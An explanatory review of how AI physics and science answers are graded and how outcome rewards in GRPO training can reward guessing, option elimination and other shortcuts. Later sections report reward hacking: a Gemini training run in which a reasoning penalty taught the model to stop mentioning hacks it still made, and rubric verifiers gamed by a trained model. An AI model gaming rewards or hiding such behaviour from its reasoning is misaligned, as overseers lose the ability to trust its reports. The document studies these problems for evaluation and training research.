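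Three physics graduate students scored 300 of the responses with the same rubric. They agreed with the model judges 93% of the time about whether a response deserved full marks for both answer and steps, and were slightly stricter overall. This suggests that the judges apply the rubric much as a physicist would, but it isn't evidence that a response that loses marks is unsound. Model judges did badly on diagrams, which are often part of the working in physics. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 gave generated diagrams average scores of 0.51 to 0.75, while the students gave them 0.10 to 0.29.

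*PHYSELITE* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) grades the model's own derivation instead of looking for the steps of the reference solution. Its 11,586 problems come from the training materials of physics olympiad contestants. Three model judges divide each response into steps and score each step 1, 0.5 or 0. Every model scored higher on steps than on answers. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 49.6 on steps and 28.1 on answers, mostly because a solution can begin well and fail later.

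Xu and colleagues don't report how often a correct answer came with a wrong step, but they say that Grok-4.2, which answered 33.7% of the problems correctly, "fully completes" 21.8%. If this means that every step earned full marks, then on at least 11.9% of the problems the model answered correctly but lost marks on some step. That step may have been incomplete rather than false, since the judges can deduct half a mark for an incomplete step.

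Experts graded 800 of these responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judges' average score differed from the experts' by 0.06 in mechanics and 0.13 in optics, with the other subjects in between. This checks the overall step scores fairly thoroughly. But no model answered more than about a third of the problems correctly, so the sample probably contains few right answers with flawed working, and the published score differences are not broken down for those answers. The judges also had the reference answer, which did not help graders with such solutions in the experiment by Yeadon and colleagues.

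Claude Sonnet 4 chose the correct option on one of the 1,412 multiple-choice questions for Chinese high schools in *MULTI-PHYSICS* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2025), despite two errors in its working. It wrongly assumed that two connected bodies had accelerations of equal size, and then got the direction of a force wrong. Luo and colleagues suggest that models with low step scores and unexpectedly high answer scores may be guessing, but they don't count such cases.

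Their step scores need more caution than those of the other two benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Flash alone judged every step, including those in its own solutions, and Luo and colleagues do not report that physicists checked its judgments. Self-grading may not be a serious problem. Yeadon and colleagues found no consistent sign that Gemini 3.1 Pro graded its own solutions more leniently, although their sample could only have revealed a difference of about 20 percentage points or more.

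### Why steps are hard to grade

Experts often disagree about where a solution first goes wrong. Before the main study, Yeadon and colleagues had six annotators mark the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step was the first false one. Their choices were within one step of each other 64% of the time. A model's answer may therefore be defensible even if it differs from the labeled step.

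A grader that picks a different step from the human label may still have found the same error. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) describes a solution that gives the wrong signs for sine and cosine in the fourth quadrant. The model grader explained the mistake correctly but assigned it to step 3. The human label was step 2, so the grader got no credit.

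Ambiguous labels don't explain all of the graders' difficulty, however. In the experiment by Yeadon and colleagues, graders without the reference answer named the correct first false step in 26% of the flawed solutions. On 19 solutions where the physicists, the model annotators and the final label all agreed on the step, the figure rose to only 38%.

Graders can also disagree about how much a solution must explain. In one PhysElite response, two identical balls at different temperatures come into contact, and the solver calculates each ball's entropy change as mc ln(T_f/T_i), where m is the mass, c the specific heat, and T_i and T_f the initial and final temperatures. GPT-5.2 gave the step half marks because the response didn't describe the reversible path behind the formula. The human expert gave full marks because the formula depends only on the initial and final states.

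A step grader must also accept valid methods that differ from the reference solution. One student may find a block's speed from forces and another from energy, and neither needs the other's intermediate results. A grader that looks for the key steps of the force solution can penalise the second student. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark based on theoretical physics research, has criteria for the required steps but accepts equivalent methods. It also compares the criteria with an attempt by a solver who has seen only the problem statement, which could expose a requirement that the problem doesn't justify.

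Accepting other methods makes grading harder because the grader can't rely on the reference solution and has to judge the physics itself. The average grader did this poorly on the problems from Humanity's Last Exam.

Missing working is also hard to grade. Graders that penalise every omission will reject concise but sound solutions, while graders that excuse omissions let a model avoid criticism by writing less. *PRIME* (2026), a test of graders in mathematics and engineering, includes correct answers with flawed derivations to see whether graders notice the flaws. Yet its grading instructions treat the process as correct when a solution shows no working, so a bare "2.07 s" would do better than the same answer with one bad step.

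Finally, the written working may not show how the model found the answer. In the black-body problem, a model could take 4.97 from the options and write a numerical solution that reaches that value. If every step is sound, a grader should accept it, even though the model might not have found the number without the options.

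## What does this grading reward when it is used to train a model?

Developers also use answer-only grading to train models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a score called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely. An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the final answer is correct, like the grading in MMLU or SciBench. Researchers often call training with an outcome reward reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

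*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as the dominant algorithm for this kind of training. GRPO compares attempts at the same question with one another:

- The model writes a group of attempts, for example eight.
- A program gives each attempt a reward R of 1 or 0.
- The program computes each attempt's *advantage*, (R − μ)/σ, where μ is the group's mean reward and σ is its standard deviation.
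- An update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

All the credited attempts in a group have the same advantage, so GRPO reinforces a lucky guess as strongly as a careful derivation.

### How much of the reward goes to invalid work?

Suppose 20% of a model's attempts at a four-option question contain a valid derivation and earn the reward. The other 80% end in a blind guess, and a quarter of those guesses are correct. The model is then rewarded on 40% of its attempts, and half of those rewards are for lucky guesses.

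The table shows the same calculation for a model that rules out two options before guessing, and for a free numeric answer that invalid attempts get right 2% of the time. The advantages are not divided by σ.

| Format | Invalid attempts that earn the reward | Invalid share of rewarded attempts | Average advantage, valid | Average advantage, invalid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four options, blind guess | 25% | 50% | +0.60 | −0.15 |
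| Four options, two ruled out | 50% | 67% | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| Free number | 2% | 7% | +0.78 | −0.20 |

Valid attempts have a positive advantage in every row, even where most of the rewarded attempts are invalid. In the first row, one in four invalid attempts has an advantage of +0.60, the same as a valid attempt. The other three have −0.40, so the average for invalid attempts is −0.15.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a general version of this result. Let v be the share of attempts that are valid, α the chance that a valid attempt earns the reward, and β the chance that an invalid one does. In a large group, the average advantages approach

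valid: (1 − v)(α − β)/σ

invalid: −v(α − β)/σ

Valid attempts therefore gain on average whenever α is greater than β. Wen and colleagues conclude that GRPO steadily raises the share of valid attempts. They also expect β to fall during training, which would widen the gap.

A wrong reference answer reverses the effect, because a valid derivation earns nothing while a blind guess still matches the answer key a quarter of the time. With the numbers in the first row, valid attempts would average −0.20 and invalid ones +0.05.

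### Learning better shortcuts

The average for invalid attempts combines methods that succeed at different rates. A method tends to become more common if it earns the reward more often than the average attempt at the same question. Suppose that no attempt at a question is valid, and that half of the attempts guess blindly and succeed 25% of the time, while the other half rule out two options first and succeed 50% of the time. Elimination then has an average advantage of +0.125 and blind guessing −0.125. On problems that a model can't solve, it therefore learns better shortcuts, and β rises. The model learns much less from a lucky guess, which doesn't help on the next question, than from elimination or a wording cue, which can work again.

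A model may also have to choose between trying a derivation and going straight to a shortcut such as elimination. Suppose its derivations succeed one time in five and otherwise end in a blind guess, so they earn the reward 40% of the time, while elimination earns it 50% of the time. If the model does each equally often, attempted derivations have an average advantage of −0.05 and elimination has one of +0.05. The successful derivations still have a positive advantage, so the model gets better at finishing the derivations it starts, but it also becomes less likely to start them. The proof by Wen and colleagues does not cover this choice, because it groups attempts by whether their reasoning was correct. Whether valid work becomes more common then depends on how quickly the model's derivations improve.

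In the audit by Ren and colleagues, some strong models were correct about as often with a shortcut as without one. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the published rates imply 48% with a shortcut and 45% without. Shortcuts did much worse in physics, where the three models in the prompt experiment were correct in about 14% of their solutions with a shortcut and 30% of those without. These comparisons mix different problems, whereas GRPO compares attempts at the same one. If models mostly take shortcuts on harder problems, the figures understate how well a shortcut does compared with an honest attempt at the same problem.

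Multiple choice also gives a model more opportunities to learn from invalid work. If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. When a model guesses blindly on a four-option question, at least one of eight attempts is correct in about 90% of groups. When it must supply a number instead, and each guess has a 2% chance of being marked correct, this happens in only 15% of groups.

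A loose numeric tolerance removes the reward for correcting a mistake that shifts the answer only slightly. With a 5% tolerance, for example, attempts at the 40-degree pendulum problem earn the same reward with or without the amplitude correction, so training doesn't favour including it.

### Training on the same questions with different options

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, tested how the options affect training. They split 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro into 8,004 for training and 1,413 for testing. They removed distractors at random to make versions with two, four, six and eight options, then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B on each version with GRPO, using eight attempts per question.

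Training on two options instead of ten raises the success rate of a blind guess from 10% to 50%, but accuracy on the ten-option test fell only moderately, from 58.6% to 52.4% for Llama and from 50.1% to 46.7% for Qwen. On the two-option test, the models trained on two options did better, by 3 points for Llama and 9 for Qwen. Guo and colleagues conclude that matching the number of options in training and testing matters more than having many options.

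These results also suggest that the models partly learned how to answer one format of question. After two-option training, both models chose A and B too often on ten-option questions, although the researchers had spread the right answers evenly over the letters. In another experiment with Qwen2.5 14B, two-option training raised accuracy on two-option questions from 81.9% to 86.1%, but on ten-option questions only from 62.6% to 62.9%. Better knowledge of the subjects should have raised both. Ten-option training raised both, by 2 and 5 points respectively.

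Guo and colleagues tested the quality of the distractors by keeping the right answer and only one distractor per question. They measured a distractor's strength by how often a model chose it when the model answered wrongly. The table shows accuracy on the ten-option test when the model being trained had also rated the distractors.

| Distractors in training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
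| The weakest one | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| A random one | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| The strongest one | 53.2% | 47.0% |
| All nine | 58.6% | 50.1% |

The harm from weak distractors is clearer than the benefit of strong ones, which Guo and colleagues emphasise. Choosing the strongest distractor instead of a random one added less than a point, which is within the sampling error of a test this size. Choosing the weakest one lowered scores by 3 points for Llama and 7 for Qwen.

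With the weakest distractors, the models soon answered many of the questions correctly on every attempt, and their responses became shorter. Guo and colleagues interpret this as the models skipping detailed reasoning. But a question that a model always gets right stops contributing to its training, so lower test scores could come from a lack of useful questions as well as from a learned shortcut, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

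### Gains from rewritten distractors

Guo and colleagues then developed a way to replace weak distractors. A language model writes a new distractor, and the model they plan to train answers the question several times. The new distractor stays if it attracts more of the wrong answers than the weakest existing one. Another check rejects distractors that mean the same as the right answer, such as "thiamine" when the key is "vitamin B1". The researchers ran seven rounds on about 10,000 medical exam questions from the MedQA dataset and compared the result with other ways of using the same questions. The table gives average accuracy on five medical tests.

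| Training data | Qwen2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 39.4% | 48.6% |
| Original options | 40.9% | 49.5% |
| Options removed | 40.8% | 50.5% |
| Options removed, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.9% | 50.9% |
| Questions rewritten for short answers | 40.4% | 50.5% |
| New distractors | 42.6% | 51.9% |

The paper's main gains of 3.2 and 3.3 points are measured against the models without further training. Training with the new distractors improved on training with the original options by 1.7 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. The paper's repeated runs don't show how reliable these smaller gains are, because the averages listed for the original options are almost identical to those for the untrained models. A smaller experiment on law questions, averaged over three runs, found a gain of 2.7 points over the original options.

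Removing the options raised Llama's scores by 1.0 to 1.5 points and barely helped Qwen. This comparison favours training with options, because four of the five tests are multiple choice. The exception, PubMedQA, asks for short answers. On that test, Llama scored higher after training without options (78.3% to 78.8%) than with the new distractors (77.6%), while Qwen scored highest with the new distractors.

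All these scores count only final answers. Guo and colleagues also graded the reasoning in a sample of responses. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the reasoning, and people verified its judgments. They measured the *spurious reward rate*, the share of responses that earned the reward with flawed reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, it fell from 24.1% with two options to 9.5% with ten, and on MedQA, it fell from 26.0% with weak distractors to 11.0% with the new ones.

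Better options therefore made the reward more accurate, but blind guessing was not the only problem. If the models had only guessed blindly when their reasoning failed, going from two options to ten should have cut the rate to a fifth, or about 5%. The observed rate was 9.5%. Assuming that about the same share of responses had flawed reasoning in both versions, this suggests that invalid attempts ended on the right option about twice as often as blind guesses would. The sample doesn't show whether training on better options makes a model more likely to derive its answers on new questions.

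### What developers did with multiple-choice data

Some developers avoid multiple-choice questions in this kind of training. Guo and colleagues report that the teams behind two Chinese reasoning models, Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5, either discarded such questions or converted them to open-ended ones. The Nemotron-CrossThink project converted the suitable questions and dropped those that depend on their options, such as "Which of the following...". Other researchers trained a medical model, AlphaMed, directly on multiple-choice questions and reported gains.

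In *FEVO*, Pang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) trained models for finance. Many of their exam questions were multiple-choice, and they feared that a model could earn rewards by guessing. They used DeepSeek-R1 to turn these into open-ended questions, sometimes making several from the options of one original. They then kept only the clear, complete and solvable questions whose answers a grader could easily check, which left about 32,000 questions.

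Pang and colleagues also had GPT-4o look for fluke answers, meaning those reached without a logical path, but only in the worked solutions used in an earlier stage of training. For reinforcement learning, they relied on the final answer because they held that a correct one "validates the entire reasoning trajectory". Removing the answer options makes that assumption safer, but the earlier audits found shortcuts in free-answer solutions too.

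Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, turned tasks with no single right answer, such as creative writing, into multiple-choice questions. They showed the model a better and a worse response and rewarded it for choosing the better one. Training only on these questions made the model's responses very short, so they added a small amount of training with a reward for writing good responses. The combined method beat ordinary preference-based training by up to 3.3 points on average across seven open-ended benchmarks. A multiple-choice reward can therefore teach something useful beyond the test format, at least in writing, though here it was combined with a second reward.

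When developers keep the options, a model may not follow the required response format, as happened in a medical project called Med-RLVR. The model was supposed to reason inside a marked block and then give a letter. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Bin Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) describes two departures from this format that the project's researchers observed in training. Sometimes the model stated only the answer inside the block, for example that ketotifen eye drops were the best treatment for itchy, watery eyes. At other times it reasoned step by step outside the block.

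Both behaviours broke the instructions, but neither is clear evidence of an invalid shortcut. A model that knows the usual treatment for itchy eyes may have little to derive, and reasoning in the wrong place can still be sound. Skipping the working would matter more on a calculation problem, where it usually means that the model has not derived its answer.

### Do outcome rewards cause shortcuts?

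Ren and colleagues conjecture that shortcuts are a rational response to outcome rewards, but they don't claim to have shown causation. Guessing an answer and checking it sometimes earns the reward, while giving up never does, and the reward is the same whether the model finds the answer by search or derives it properly.

Their comparison of model versions gives the conjecture only limited support. They gave successive versions from three families the same 289 problems and measured the share of all solutions that used a shortcut. Each family's solutions were assessed by a single judge from outside that family, so the rates can be compared within a family but not between families.

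| Family | Versions, oldest first | Solutions with a shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT | 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | 49.5%, 39.1%, 37.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.5, 3, 3.1 | 20.7%, 14.9%, 13.4% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 50.3%, 43.2%, 20.4%, 35.2% |

The rate fell in six of the seven upgrades. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which was also less accurate than its predecessor. Better models need shortcuts less often because they solve more problems properly. This explains only part of the fall, because the rate followed the same pattern among problems that the models hadn't solved properly.

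The falling rates show that training as a whole can reduce shortcuts, which one wouldn't expect if outcome rewards inevitably led to more of them. But the rates don't show what outcome rewards contributed, because an upgrade can change the data, the size of the model and several rewards at once. For the same reason, the rise in Opus 4.8 can't be attributed to outcome rewards.

Wen and colleagues provide more direct evidence that outcome rewards can improve reasoning. Earlier researchers had compared models by *Pass@K*, the share of problems for which at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. They found that models without this training catch up with trained ones when K is large, and concluded that training only makes a model's existing solutions more frequent. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the untrained models' right answers came from wrong or incomplete reasoning, so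 they counted a right answer only if an eight-billion-parameter model also judged the reasoning correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model did better after training for every K up to 1,024.

That judge may have been too lenient, like many of the graders discussed earlier. A model gets credit for a problem if the judge wrongly accepts even one of its 1,024 attempts. But this would probably help the untrained model more, if it has more right answers with flawed reasoning, so it doesn't explain the result. A judge that wrongly rejected sound but brief solutions could favour the trained model instead. The experiments also centred on mathematics, so they don't show what happens when the rewards come from four-option science questions.

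Some evidence points the other way. Most of the strongest reasoning models that Raman and colleagues tested gained more from seeing the answer options than the non-reasoning models did. Outcome rewards on multiple-choice questions could have taught these models to use the options. But a model that reasons at length can also test each option more thoroughly, even if no reward taught it to.

Guo and colleagues' experiments come closest to a controlled test, because they changed the options and kept the stems and models the same. Weak distractors led to shorter responses and lower accuracy, which is good evidence that easily guessed questions make worse training data. To test the conjecture itself, researchers would have to train copies of one model with different rewards and check how often each copy takes shortcuts on new free-answer problems. Ren and colleagues recommend a controlled training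 experiment as the next step.

### Penalising the written reasoning

If rewarding only the answer allows shortcuts, developers could also penalise signs of them in the working. Bin Tarek and Beheshti did this for the two Med-RLVR behaviours. They subtracted one penalty for text before the reasoning block and another when the block resembled stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". They report better-formatted reasoning, less of the unwanted behaviour and good accuracy. But the second penalty depends on this resemblance, not on whether the reasoning is sound, so a model could avoid it by adding a few plausible sentences around a guessed answer.

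Google encountered a related problem while developing its Gemini models. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. They use this run to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng reproduces in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model.

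The researchers looked for *reward hacking*, or earning a reward in a way its designers did not intend. During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

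In a comparable run where the reward no longer had access to the model's reasoning, the amount of hacking-related language stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning its hacks. But this was one small run with one comparison, and the quoted figures don't show how often this would happen with science problems.

A penalty of this kind could make the audits described earlier less reliable. The audit by Ren and colleagues found some of its clearest shortcuts because the model mentioned them in its working, for example by writing that it would "bet on a small solution". A model trained to leave out such remarks could still take the same shortcut, and a reader would have less evidence of it.

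### Rewarding the content of a solution

Developers can instead reward a response for meeting a list of criteria, or *rubric*. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question had its own rubric, and a model called the verifier decided which criteria a response met. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met:

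reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

Qwen2.5 7B was trained with GRPO, once with GPT-4o mini as a weak verifier and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, judged the same responses but had no influence on the training.

At checkpoints 25 training steps apart, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier had newly credited and measured how many the whole panel rejected.

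| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. The medical model showed the same problem on HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers, where it lost a quarter of its gain later in training.

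These error rates are much higher than the verifiers' ordinary ones. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 5.5% of the science criteria by the panel's standard, but 19% to 28% of its new credits during training were wrong. Some of this difference is expected, because newly credited criteria are more likely to be borderline cases. But the rising error rate with GPT-4o mini suggests that the model being trained was increasingly learning to satisfy the verifier without meeting the criteria. A grader's accuracy on ordinary solutions is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy when it supplies the reward.

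Weak and strong verifiers made similar mistakes. They credited responses that met only part of a criterion, treated implied points as stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. Such a verifier could credit a physics derivation that mentions energy conservation but never shows that it applies.

Even after training with a better verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original one. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. All the criteria had positive weights, and the gains came mostly from criteria that check whether a response contains something. A false extra statement therefore did not lower the reward unless a criterion covered it. A reward based on the key steps of a physics solution, like the step score in OmniPhys, could have the same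 weakness.
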